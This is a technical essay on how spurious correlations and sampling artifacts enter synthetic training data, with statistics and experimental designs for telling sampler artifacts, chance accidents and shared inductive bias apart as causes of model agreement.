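# Planting spurious sampling artifacts in synthetic datasets to test whether models inherit them

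## Why models agree, and how artifacts enter generated data

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers in a finite set of examples, in the hope that the match will carry over to new inputs. Some of the patterns that produce a match belong to the task, while others, called artifacts or spurious correlations, come from how the examples were collected. Researchers can plant an artifact in training data, keep a record of the correct rule, and then check whether the trained models have picked up the artifact. Synthetic data suit this purpose because a program generates them to a known recipe. These experiments bear on the wider question of why two models trained separately give the same answer.

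In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used data from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Agreement above one third is unsurprising, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and two half-informed models could easily pick the same one. Tempting options are a much less plausible explanation for 99.87%, but an observer can't determine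 the actual explanation from the answers alone.

Four causes could produce such a match. Both models may have learned the true rule, the process that fixes the correct answer for every possible input, in which case their shared answer counts as an error only because the answer key is faulty. Both may have learned a sampler artifact, a correlation that the data collection method builds into every dataset it produces. Both may have learned a sample accident, a correlation that arose by chance in one dataset on which they both trained. Or the data may not have determined the answer, and the models gave the same one because they share an inductive bias, which is anything in a learner other than its data, such as its architecture or training procedure, that makes it settle on one solution over another.

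### A toy world

A small example can show the difference between these causes. Each input has three binary features, *a*, *b* and *c*. The correct label is 1 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1, and 0 otherwise (the "exclusive or" function). Feature *c* does not affect the label. The world is this rule applied to the eight possible inputs. A sampler is the procedure that chooses which inputs enter a dataset, and a training sample is one finite dataset it draws.

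| *a* | *b* | *c* | Correct label | Does *c* match the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

A fair sampler picks each row with equal probability, so *c* matches the label half the time on average and carries no information about it. If a skewed sampler instead picks the matching rows three times out of four, every label is still correct, but a model that ignores *a* and *b* and copies *c* will score about 75% on any test set drawn by the same sampler. This correlation is a sampler artifact, and a bigger sample will not remove it.

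Chance can produce the same pattern. In a sample of 20 examples from the fair sampler, *c* matches the label in 15 or more about 2% of the time. Real inputs have many features, and with 100 independent irrelevant ones, about two would match the label at least 15 times in an average sample of 20. Such a match is a sample accident. A list of 20 examples with 15 matches looks the same whichever sampler it came from. A second draw helps tell them apart, because the skewed sampler will again give around 15 matches and the fair one around 10.

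Published definitions do not always distinguish sampler artifacts from accidents. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a dataset artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training distribution but would not in an ideal distribution representing the intended task. This describes a sampler artifact, but the same passage introduces spurious correlations as those "specific to the training dataset used", which describes an accident equally well.

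A different example shows the effect of inductive bias. Suppose the sampler never picks the two rows in which *a* and *b* are both 1. The remaining six rows fit both the true rule, exclusive or, and the rule "answer 1 if *a* or *b* is 1". "Or" is simpler by a common measure, because a single weighted sum with a threshold can compute it but can't compute exclusive or. Two learners with simplicity bias, the tendency to settle on the simpler of several patterns that fit, would both wrongly answer 1 on the missing rows. The sampler left out the rows that distinguish the two rules (and in doing so made *a* and *b* each predictive of the label), but the learners' shared bias determined their answers on those rows. A learner with a different bias could answer 0 after training on the same data.

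There is some evidence that quite different networks share such preferences. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that convolutional networks and transformers, two designs for image recognition, perform about equally well when computing power, data and training recipe are matched. They also cite image generators of different designs that turn the same starting noise into near-identical pictures. If those generators were trained on the same pictures, the shared training data might explain the similarity.

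In practice, simplicity bias and sampling artifacts act together. If the sampler is so skewed that it produces only matching rows, copying *c* fits the data exactly as well as the true rule does. Copying *c* is then a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails on other data where the intended rule still holds. Simplicity bias favours this shortcut because it needs only one feature, while the true rule needs two.

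### How artifacts get into generated data

A generator can introduce an artifact that nobody intended. For example, a program might discard the input in which all three features are 1 because its designer considered that case degenerate. In the seven remaining rows, *c* is 1 in half of those with label 1 but only a third of those with label 0. The filter doesn't refer to the label, but it makes the label correlate with a feature that the rule ignores. Generators for research datasets have many filters, templates and balancing steps, and any of them could create a similar correlation.

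An experimenter can plant an artifact by changing the sampler's probabilities, so that every later draw also has the pattern. Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the sampler fair and compose one dataset by hand so that *c* matches the label unusually often. This plants a sample accident, because fresh draws will lack the pattern on average. The labels stay correct in both cases. Overwriting the labels to fit *c* would be a different experiment, because a model that followed *c* would then be reproducing the answers it was trained on, which would be hard to call a mistake.

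All of this assumes that the data come from a program whose rule the experimenter wrote. "Synthetic" data can also mean text that one language model generates to train another. In that case, nobody has written down the rule, and the generating model can add its own artifacts.

### Testing for inheritance

A model may or may not exploit an artifact, meaning a spurious correlation, in its training data, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues note. A model inherits the artifact if it uses it after training. Measuring inheritance takes conflict probes, which are inputs on which the artifact and the true rule give different answers. In the toy world, these are the four rows marked "no". A model that copies *c* gets all four wrong, and a model that computes the rule gets all four right, but a test set from a heavily skewed sampler contains few or none of these rows.

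Conflict probes also exist for natural language. One is HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues published in 2019 for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In common training sets for that task, word overlap correlates with the answer "it follows". HANS includes pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, such as "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall".

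Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a similar check on IMDB film reviews, some of which contain a numerical rating. They trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative, then altered the ratings in 100 test reviews. Deleting the rating changed 9% of predictions, replacing it with 10 minus the original changed 34%, and giving positive reviews a 1 and negative reviews a 10 changed 38%. The classifier evidently used the rating, and was affected far more by a contradictory rating than by a missing one. But most predictions stayed the same even with the most extreme ratings, so the classifier inherited the artifact only partially.

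When there are only two labels, any error on a conflict probe matches the artifact's answer, so a model that guessed at random would appear to follow *c* half the time. A comparison model trained without the planted artifact provides a baseline. A model could also memorise all eight inputs. Adding background features that neither the rule nor the artifact uses increases the number of possible inputs, so the probes can be inputs that are absent from every model's training data.

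Larger worlds also allow comparisons between pairs of models. Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Two models trained on the same dataset with different seeds form a same-sample pair, and they are exposed to the same accidents and the same sampler artifacts. Two models trained on datasets that one sampler drew separately, with no examples in common, form a fresh-sample pair, which shares the sampler but not the accidents. If models agree on wrong answers in a same-sample pair but not in a fresh-sample pair, that points to an accident. If they also agree in a fresh-sample pair, the sampler or the inductive bias is the likelier source, and the experimenter can change one while holding the other fixed.

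### What web data do not allow

Hardly any of this is possible with web data. It comes with no given rule, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues can call the film ratings an artifact only by assuming that the task is to judge sentiment from prose. Someone trying to predict the reviewer's opinion by any means would treat the rating as excellent evidence. Editing is also harder, because changing an 8/10 to a 2/10 makes the review's correct label debatable, whereas flipping *c* leaves the correct label unchanged. Redrawing is limited because, although a researcher can split a web corpus into halves that share no documents, both halves still come from the process that put those documents online, and nobody can rerun that process with different habits.

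Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, describes the world, the data and the model as entangled, because they are hard to vary independently outside the laboratory. Park instead uses the coordinates of 5,075 real cities as the world and generates training data from them with seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The models receive city identifiers and answers but never coordinates. Park adds that earlier synthetic frameworks typically did not distinguish explicitly between the underlying world and the way data are sampled from it. Studying artifacts requires this distinction, because a correlation in the data is an artifact only if the underlying world lacks it. With the city data, one could plant an artifact by choosing pairs so that an even identifier usually goes with a long distance.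 Every distance would be correct, and the identifier would still be irrelevant to geography.

### Shared reality or shared data

The same ambiguity affects a dispute about why large networks resemble one another internally. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training data, objective and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). In their view, a picture and its caption are projections of the same underlying events, so a model that captures enough of either will arrive at the same structure. They expect convergence for several reasons. Fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to reach an optimum that small ones miss, and a bias toward simple solutions, which they think grows with model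 size, narrows the choice further. Alignment between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a measure whose maximum is 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong. They also grant that special-purpose systems may rely on shortcuts "detached from reality".

Simplicity bias draws models toward reality only if reality is the simplest fit to the data the sampler delivers. In the toy world with only matching rows, it leads learner after learner to *c* instead. Huh and colleagues could reply that enough varied data and enough tasks will eliminate such shortcuts, and a few conflicting rows would indeed expose *c*. But this works only if the added data do not all carry the same skew.

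That condition may not hold, given where the data come from. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, note that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all trained on subsets of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and that the first three also trained on Wikipedia and books. Overlapping data could by itself make models alike. In their own, much smaller experiments, models were more similar when their data overlapped more and when their tasks overlapped more, which gives some support to each side.

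*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further, objecting on philosophical grounds that measured alignment may partly reflect random or spurious correlations. It also argues that methods based on covariance cannot resolve the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds equally to two things that always occur together, the response alone does not determine which of them the state represents. In the toy world with only matching rows, for example, a state that tracks the rule cannot be distinguished from one that tracks *c* without a conflict probe. Simon and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to universal representations, also caution that the extent of convergence is not fully known and that the finding depends heavily on the chosen measure of similarity.

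Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), who argue for convergence, compared 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* and found that the directions between pairs of inputs agree substantially from one model to another. They acknowledge that contemporary foundation models can't have completely independent training data, and that fully disentangling shared data from shared world structure at scale "remains an open question". They offer partial checks. Untrained networks of the same architecture show almost no agreement, so architecture alone can't explain it. Agreement also persists between models whose makers curated their data differently, and between vision and language models, whose training data has little direct overlap. The vision-language check is better at excluding shared files than shared selection, because people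 photograph and write about many of the same things, and a skew in what reaches the web can therefore appear in both pictures and text.

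## Theory: chance correlations in a sample and what redrawing it reveals

Two models can share a chance correlation only if their training sample contains one strong enough to learn. In a synthetic world, a short calculation gives the strength of chance correlations, and a second gives what comparing pairs of models can reveal about them.

### How strong an accident can be

Suppose a fair sampler draws n examples, and the label and an irrelevant feature are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If an example scores +1 when the feature matches the label and −1 when it doesn't, the average score is very nearly the sample correlation between them. A feature that matches the label in a fraction m of the examples therefore has a correlation of about 2m − 1. Each score has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of n independent scores has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. With 1,000 examples, the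 standard deviation is about 0.03, so a typical irrelevant feature matches the label in 48% to 52% of them.

A learner can exploit whichever feature happens to match best, so the largest correlation matters more than the typical one. The chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations from its mean falls off roughly as exp(−z²/2). Among d irrelevant features, about d·exp(−z²/2) will lie beyond z, and the largest sits near the point where this count drops to one, at z = √(2 ln d). The largest accidental correlation is therefore about

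√(2 ln d / n).

With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, the formula gives 0.136, which is slightly too high. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a sharper result for independent features. The square of the largest correlation, measured in standard deviations, is close to 2 ln d − ln ln d plus a random term that does not grow with d. This puts the median largest correlation at 0.126, so the best of the 10,000 features matches the label in about 56% of examples (or mismatches it in 56%, which is just as useful to a learner). With 100,000 examples, the largest correlation falls to about 0.013, and the best feature matches in only 50.6%. Adding features has far less effect than adding examples. Going from 10,000 features to a million raises the largest correlation by about a fifth.

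Real features are rarely independent of one another, but this seems to make little difference. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 irrelevant features with samples of 50, 100 and 200, once with all of them independent and once with half of them correlated at 0.8. They found that the largest accidental correlation did not depend very strongly on whether the features were correlated with one another.

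In a second draw of 1,000 examples, the feature with the strongest correlation in the first draw is no different from the other irrelevant features. Its correlation again has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03, and the chance that it again exceeds 0.1 in either direction is about 1 in 640. The second sample will have about 16 features beyond 0.1, as the first did, but almost certainly different ones.

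A feature that matches the label 56% of the time could still influence a learner, even though the true rule matches every time. In the toy world, neither *a* nor *b* alone predicts the label under a fair sampler, because exclusive or depends on the two together. A learner that starts by examining features one at a time would therefore find only chance correlations, and the 56% feature would be the strongest of them. Once the learner found the full rule, it would no longer need that feature. Experiments are needed to determine whether a neural network relies on such features and, if so, for how long.

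### Many small accidents together

A learner can also combine several chance correlations. If the features are nearly uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with the label add up to roughly the squared correlation of their best weighted combination. In a sample of 1,000, combining the ten best of the 10,000 features this way would give a correlation of about 0.35 and predict roughly 64% of the training labels correctly, compared with 50% of the labels in a fresh sample.

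In 1983, the statistician David Freedman generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns and tried to predict one column from the other 50. In such a table, a linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the 50 columns to the one being predicted, explains on average about half of that column's variance, even though the columns are unrelated. If an analyst then keeps only the columns that pass a significance test and refits the model, the result looks like a real finding. Statisticians call this Freedman's paradox. Freedman concluded that, with many unrelated variables and no model clearly specified in advance, uncritical use of standard methods leads to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

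Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, repeated the exercise on 10,000 random tables of 40 rows and 21 columns. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes columns according to their statistical significance. For the columns it kept, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, zero, only 41.9% of the time instead of the expected 95%. The estimates clustered on either side of zero, with a gap in the middle, because the procedure kept a column only if its estimated effect happened to be large. Selection also exaggerated real effects. When they gave one column a true effect of 0.05, its estimate averaged 0.168 in the models that included it.

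Averaging over all 1,048,576 possible regressions, weighting better fits more heavily, restored the intervals to about 95% coverage. This is a reason to expect averaging to weaken the effect of chance correlations in other learners too. But all the regressions were fitted to the same 40 rows, so the average still reflects chance correlations in those rows, though less strongly.

Using real data from 90 people, Fan and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from 47,292 other gene-expression readings per person. A standard selection method picked 25 readings, and the refitted prediction had a correlation of 0.92 with the response. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the simple formula allows a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the single best of 47,292 irrelevant readings in 90 people. Fan and colleagues propose comparing the 0.92 with the distribution of the best fit obtainable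 from any 25 irrelevant readings, and calling the discovery spurious if it falls below the 90th or 95th percentile. In a synthetic world, an experimenter can check this more directly by drawing another sample.

### Chance against a skewed sampler

More data weakens an accident but not a sampler artifact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show this with a simple model of biased data collection. Someone draws examples from an unbiased source in which a feature occurs equally often with both labels. Whenever the feature appears with label 0, the collector rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Out of 100 candidates with the feature, all 50 with label 1 survive, as do 50(1 − r) of those with label 0. The share with label 1 is therefore

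1 / (2 − r),

whatever the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues do not claim that people literally collect data this way, only that the outcome resembles the biases found in existing datasets. The skewed sampler in the toy world, where *c* matched the label three times out of four, corresponds to rejecting two thirds of the mismatching rows.

A large enough sample reveals even a slight bias. If a sampler rejects 5% of the examples in which a feature and the label don't match, the feature matches the label in 51.3% of those that remain. In a sample of 1,000, this bias is hidden among 10,000 irrelevant features, the best of which matches the label 56% of the time by chance. In a sample of 100,000, the best irrelevant feature matches only 50.6% of the time, so the biased feature is easy to distinguish.

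Gardner and colleagues turned this into a test for artifacts. For a word that appears n times, they compare p̂, the share of its appearances that go with a given label, with the share p₀ expected if the word carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

They applied it to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels: the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Here p₀ is one third. Because they tested 28,000 words at once, they divided their 1% significance level by 28,000. This Bonferroni correction guards against the largest chance correlation, which √(2 ln d / n) describes. A word that appears 1,000 times must then occur with one label about 41% of the time to count as an artifact, and a word that appears 100,000 times about 34.1%. Very many words passed, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near", but far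 fewer did in a random subset with 24% of the data. A random subset has the same underlying skew, so fewer words passed because the test had less power, not because the data was cleaner.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models had picked up these correlations by giving single-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it against the 50 least associated. The model's probability for the label was higher for the strongly associated words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points for entailment. Single-word inputs are unnatural, and they acknowledge that a model may treat the same words differently in context. The experiment also doesn't include a comparison with a fresh sample. The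 Bonferroni correction makes chance an unlikely source for the strongest correlations, but it can't show whether they come from a bias in how people wrote the sentences or from what the words mean.

### Correlated is not the same as irrelevant

Gardner and colleagues would say this last distinction doesn't matter for a single word. They define a competency problem as a task in which no individual feature carries information about the label, and argue that language understanding is such a task. The word "amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it, so a competent reader would not judge by that word alone. In their view, every correlation between a single feature and a label in a language task is spurious. They allow exceptions in practice. In a test of whether a phrase attaches to a verb or a noun, they note that "of" almost never attaches to "have",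 and they don't count that correlation as an artifact.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy grammar that generates reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". If pizza reviews tend to be positive and sushi reviews negative, "pizza" predicts a positive label. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to that word because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment. The correlation is an artifact in the ordinary sense, and it will mislead a model wherever people prefer sushi.

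Now suppose that one review in ten uses a negated verb ("wasn't delicious"), regardless of sentiment. Positive adjectives then go with positive sentiment 90% of the time. This also violates the competency condition, even though the data collection isn't at fault and changing the adjective changes the answer. The correlation disappears only if negation occurs in exactly half of both the positive and the negative reviews. In that case neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, although changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein expects this balance to be extremely rare in larger grammars. He concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for spuriousness, and that spuriousness can't be usefully defined without knowledge of the task.

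The balanced grammar is a verbal version of the toy world's exclusive or, in which *a* and *b* both matter although neither is informative alone. Under a skewed sampler, *c* becomes informative even though it doesn't matter. For natural language, Eisenstein's argument is stronger, since "delicious" correlates with praise partly because of what the word means. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports him, arguing that features on which the label partly depends are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. In a synthetic world, the experimenter has the missing knowledge of the task, having written the rule. The competency condition is still useful for choosing that rule, because if the relevant features are individually uninformative under the fair sampler, every strong single-feature correlation in the data comes from chance or from planting.

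### What pairs of models can measure

Suppose now that someone has trained many models and can see only their predictions. For a fixed test input, let f be a model's prediction, such as the probability it gives to label 1. This prediction depends on the training sample and the seed.

For each sample, the predictions have a mean and a variance across all seeds. V_S is the variance of these means across samples, and V_r is the average of these variances over samples. By the law of total variance, V_S and V_r add up to the total variance of the prediction.

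The expected squared difference between two independent draws from any distribution is twice its variance. The models in a same-sample pair are two independent draws, by seed, for one fixed sample, so their expected squared difference is 2V_r. The models in a fresh-sample pair differ in both sample and seed, which makes theirs 2(V_S + V_r). Subtracting one from the other leaves

2(V_S + V_r) − 2V_r = 2V_S.

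With V_S = 0.03 and V_r = 0.01, for example, the expected squared difference is 0.02 for same-sample pairs and 0.08 for fresh-sample pairs. Half the gap between them is 0.03, which equals V_S. The sample accounts for three quarters of the variance in the prediction, and models trained on the same sample have that part in common. When predictions are 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, so the same formulas give disagreement rates.

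The average prediction over all samples and seeds does not appear in any of these expressions, because an error shared by all the models cancels when two of them are compared. Suppose the correct answer to a conflict probe is 0, but a sampler artifact leads the models to give label 1 an average probability of 0.7. With a variance of 0.03 from samples and 0.01 from seeds, their expected squared error is 0.7² + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.53, of which 0.49 comes from the shared error. If the average prediction were 0.1 with the same variances, the expected squared error would be only 0.05, but the expected squared difference would still be 0.02 for same-sample pairs and 0.08 for fresh-sample pairs. Low disagreement is therefore not evidence of accuracy, and neither is the absence of a gap between same-sample and fresh-sample pairs.

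V_S also includes every effect of the sample on the prediction, whether or not it involves a planted feature. For example, one sample may have more examples near the test input than another. To attribute part of V_S to a particular accident, the experimenter has to check that predictions move towards the answer implied by that accident, which again requires conflict probes.

### Separating the sample from the seed

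Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, used this decomposition to study the effect of width, the number of units in each layer. They trained 100 networks at each width, combining 10 training samples with 10 seeds. Beyond the width at which the networks could easily fit their data, the variance due to the seed fell as width increased. The variance due to the sample rose slowly and then levelled off, and it made up most of the remaining variance. If larger networks of other designs behave in the same way, pairs trained on the same sample will usually agree closely, and whatever they share from that sample will be easy to detect. This is quite an extrapolation, because the networks in the study were plain ones with a single hidden layer.

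Neal and colleagues created their training sets by resampling one original dataset with replacement (the bootstrap). This is reasonable when there is only one dataset, but the resulting sets are not fresh samples. Each contains about 63% of the original examples, and any two share about 40% of the originals. More seriously, if a feature happens to match the label 56% of the time in the original dataset, it will match 56% of the time on average in the resampled ones. A chance correlation in the original dataset therefore behaves like a sampler artifact, and its effect largely cancels when one bootstrap model is compared with another. With synthetic data, the experimenter can avoid this problem by drawing each training set from the generator.

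The decomposition is also ambiguous, because the effect of a sample may depend on the seed, and this interaction belongs to neither alone. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) splits the total variance into three parts: V_D for the data, V_P for the model's random initial parameters, and V_PD for what the two explain together beyond what each explains separately. In this notation V_S is V_D, while V_r is V_P + V_PD. Averaging over samples first and seeds second would instead assign the interaction to the data. In the simplified model that Adlam and Pennington analysed, the variance rises sharply at the size where the model can only just fit its training data. This spike comes from the interaction, so one order of averaging attributes it to optimisation and the other to sampling.

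An experimenter can measure the interaction by adding pairs of models with the same seed but fresh samples, whose expected squared difference is 2(V_D + V_PD). Suppose that the 0.01 of seed variance in the earlier example consists of V_P = 0.002 and V_PD = 0.008. The expected squared difference would then be 0.02 for pairs with the same sample and different seeds, 0.076 for pairs with the same seed and different samples, and 0.08 for pairs that share neither. Adding the first two figures, subtracting the third and halving the result recovers V_PD = 0.008. A large interaction would mean that models trained on the same sample learn a chance correlation with some seeds but not with others, which an experiment with one seed per sample would not reveal.

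### The table of predictions

Neither formula covers a change of sampler. If models from the original and changed samplers have average predictions μ₁ and μ₂, the expected squared difference between one model from each group is (μ₁ − μ₂)² plus the sum of the two groups' total variances. With averages of 0.7 and 0.1 and a total variance of 0.04 in each group, this is 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. Most of it, the 0.36, comes from the common error, which cancelled in every earlier comparison.

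The table shows what to expect from a pair of models with the same learner under each of the four causes of agreement. The rows for the artifact and the accident refer to conflict probes for the misleading feature. The changed sampler lacks the artifact. For inductive bias, the probes are inputs on which the learner's preferred rule and the true one differ, such as those with *a* = *b* = 1 in the toy world when the sampler never picks them.

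| Cause of agreement | Same sample, different seeds | Fresh sample, same sampler | Fresh sample, changed sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | Both answer correctly | Both answer correctly | Both answer correctly |
| Sampler artifact | Both follow the artifact | Both follow the artifact | Only the model from the original sampler follows it |
| Sample accident | Both follow the accident | Only the model whose sample contains the accident follows it | Only the model whose sample contains the accident follows it |
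| Shared inductive bias | Both give the learner's preferred wrong answer | Both give the learner's preferred wrong answer | Both give the learner's preferred wrong answer, if the new sampler still omits the deciding inputs |

These are the extreme cases. In practice each cell holds a rate, which the experimenter compares with the baseline from models trained without the misleading feature.

Redrawing the sample exposes an accidental correlation, because the second column differs from the first only in that row. It cannot expose a sampler artifact, because every fresh sample would have the same skew. This limit applies to any study that measures only how much predictions change when the training data are redrawn. Changing the sampler does expose the artifact, if little else changes. The new sampler should produce the same number of examples, the same balance of labels and the same mixture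 of *a* and *b*, so that only the connection between *c* and the label differs.

Shared inductive bias persists under all three conditions, because a learner biased toward "or" will output 1 on the missing rows however often someone redraws the other six. Sampling the missing rows would end the error, but that would show only that the original data did not determine the answer, not why both models gave the same one. To find out why, the experimenter has to keep the data fixed and change the learner. A learner restricted to parity rules, which test whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd, would fit the six rows and output 0 on the missing two. If several quite different learners still gave the same wrong answer, they might all share a bias, and testing any finite number of learners could not rule that out.

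Gaps of this kind are normal in larger worlds. With 50 binary features there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and a uniform sample of 1,000 contains on average about 2 × 10⁻⁸ pairs that differ in exactly one feature. Gardner and colleagues point out that such data almost never include a direct test of whether changing one feature alone changes the label. A learner biased toward functions whose labels rarely change when a single feature changes can fit the sample perfectly and still be wrong about the rule.

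### Planting an accident

To plant an accident of known size, the experimenter draws a sample of, say, 1,000 examples with many irrelevant features from the fair sampler and picks one of those features at random. The feature will differ from the label in about 500 examples. Flipping its value in 150 of these, 75 in each direction to keep the feature balanced, raises the match rate from about 50% to 65%. Every label is still correct because the rule ignores this feature. The planted match rate is about nine standard deviations above the chance average for a single feature and well above the 56% expected for the best match among 10,000 features, so it won't be confused with a natural accident.

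Each sample should have a different planted feature. If the experimenter planted the same one every time, it would be a sampler artifact by definition, and fresh-sample pairs would agree on it. If the experimenter randomly chooses both the feature and whether it matches or mismatches the label for each sample, no feature correlates with the label on average.

Planting a different feature in each sample also lets every sample serve as a control for the others. Suppose there are ten samples, and models trained on the third get 30% of the probes for that sample's planted feature wrong, while models trained on the other nine get 12% of the same probes wrong. The planted correlation would then account for 18 percentage points. The 12% covers ordinary mistakes and any general tendency of the learner to use that feature. The other nine planted features should take random values in the probes, or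 their effects will mix with the one under test.

The features should also be about equally easy to learn. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) argues that the influence of a spurious correlation depends on its strength in the data, how easily the model can detect the misleading feature, and how hard the intended answer is to learn. A model that sees only shades of grey can't use a correlation with colour, however strong. Bell and colleagues tested their account on Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures in which the type of bird correlates with the background. Their measure of how much the correlation interferes with the task rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the background. If no model inherits a planted correlation, it may therefore be too weak or too hard to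 detect, or the intended rule may be too easy to learn. Repeating the experiment at several match rates, and with an easier and a harder rule, would help distinguish these explanations.

### How many samples and seeds

Training many seeds on one sample gives V_r for that sample but not V_S, while training one seed on each of many samples gives only the sum of the two. The design therefore needs several samples and several seeds per sample, and adding samples is more valuable than adding seeds. Ten samples with ten seeds each make 100 models, which form 450 same-sample pairs and 4,500 fresh-sample pairs. The 4,500 pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same ten samples. At a single test input, the standard error of a variance estimated from ten samples is nearly half the variance itself, and with 50 samples it is still about a fifth. Averaging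 over many probes helps, but only to a limited extent, because a peculiarity of one sample can affect many probes at once.

Using too few seeds also creates a bias. An average over R seeds still contains some seed noise, so the variance of these averages across samples overstates V_S by V_r/R. In the running example, two seeds per sample would give an estimate of 0.035 instead of 0.03. Taking the difference between the two kinds of pair avoids this bias.

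The complete design has a known rule, a different planted accident in each of several samples, several seeds per sample, a second sampler that lacks the first one's artifact, and a second learner. No published study appears to have run all of it. Neal and colleagues combined samples with seeds, but they resampled existing datasets that had no written rule or planted feature. Bell and colleagues varied the strength of a known correlation to judge benchmarks, but did not compare models trained on the same sample with models trained on fresh ones. Lukacs and colleagues redrew data in which the true effects were known to be zero, but fitted linear regressions, which use no seed. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Two samplers, ten samples from each, ten seeds and two learners make 400 models, and in a small synthetic world each could train in minutes.

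## Experiments that plant a misleading feature by hand

A network that can learn the true rule may still rely on a misleading feature. Since about 2020, researchers have planted such features deliberately to find out when this happens, and their results point to three influences. The first is predictivity, which is how often the feature matches the label in the training data. The second is availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The third is the number of counterexamples, the training examples in which the feature and the label disagree. This number depends on the size of the dataset as well as on predictivity. A feature that matches the label 99% of the time has 10 counterexamples in a dataset of 1,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000.

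Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. They are better evidence of how the three influences interact than of how strongly a current model would respond to any of them.

### A simple feature beside complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some are simpler than others. The simple feature ranges from 0.1 to 1 in one class and from −1 to −0.1 in the other, so one threshold separates them. On a complex feature, the two classes alternate across five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six thresholds. A typical dataset had one simple feature and 49 complex ones.

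To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced the simple feature's value in each test input with its value from another example chosen at random. The new value points to the wrong class in about half the inputs, which makes those inputs conflict probes. Accuracy falls to chance if a network relies only on the simple feature, and doesn't change if it relies on the complex ones. It fell to chance for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Randomising all the complex features at once had no effect on their predictions, and in another test a fully connected network ignored 249 complex features in favour of one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so these features were evidently not too hard to learn from that much data.

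The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs.

In these datasets, nothing in the training data makes the simple feature wrong, so using it is a mistake only if the experimenter decides that the complex features are the rule. Another of their experiments avoids this objection by making the simple feature uninformative in 10% of examples, while every complex feature still predicts the label perfectly. A network that uses only the simple feature can then reach at most 95% accuracy. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and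 fell to 50% when the simple feature was randomised, so they were relying on it even though it was the least predictive. Trying many combinations of training settings did not help.

These networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, which is higher than the simple feature alone allows. They must have fitted most of the ambiguous examples using patterns that didn't carry over to the test data. A learner exploiting accidental patterns in the sample would behave this way, but memorising individual examples would produce the same scores.

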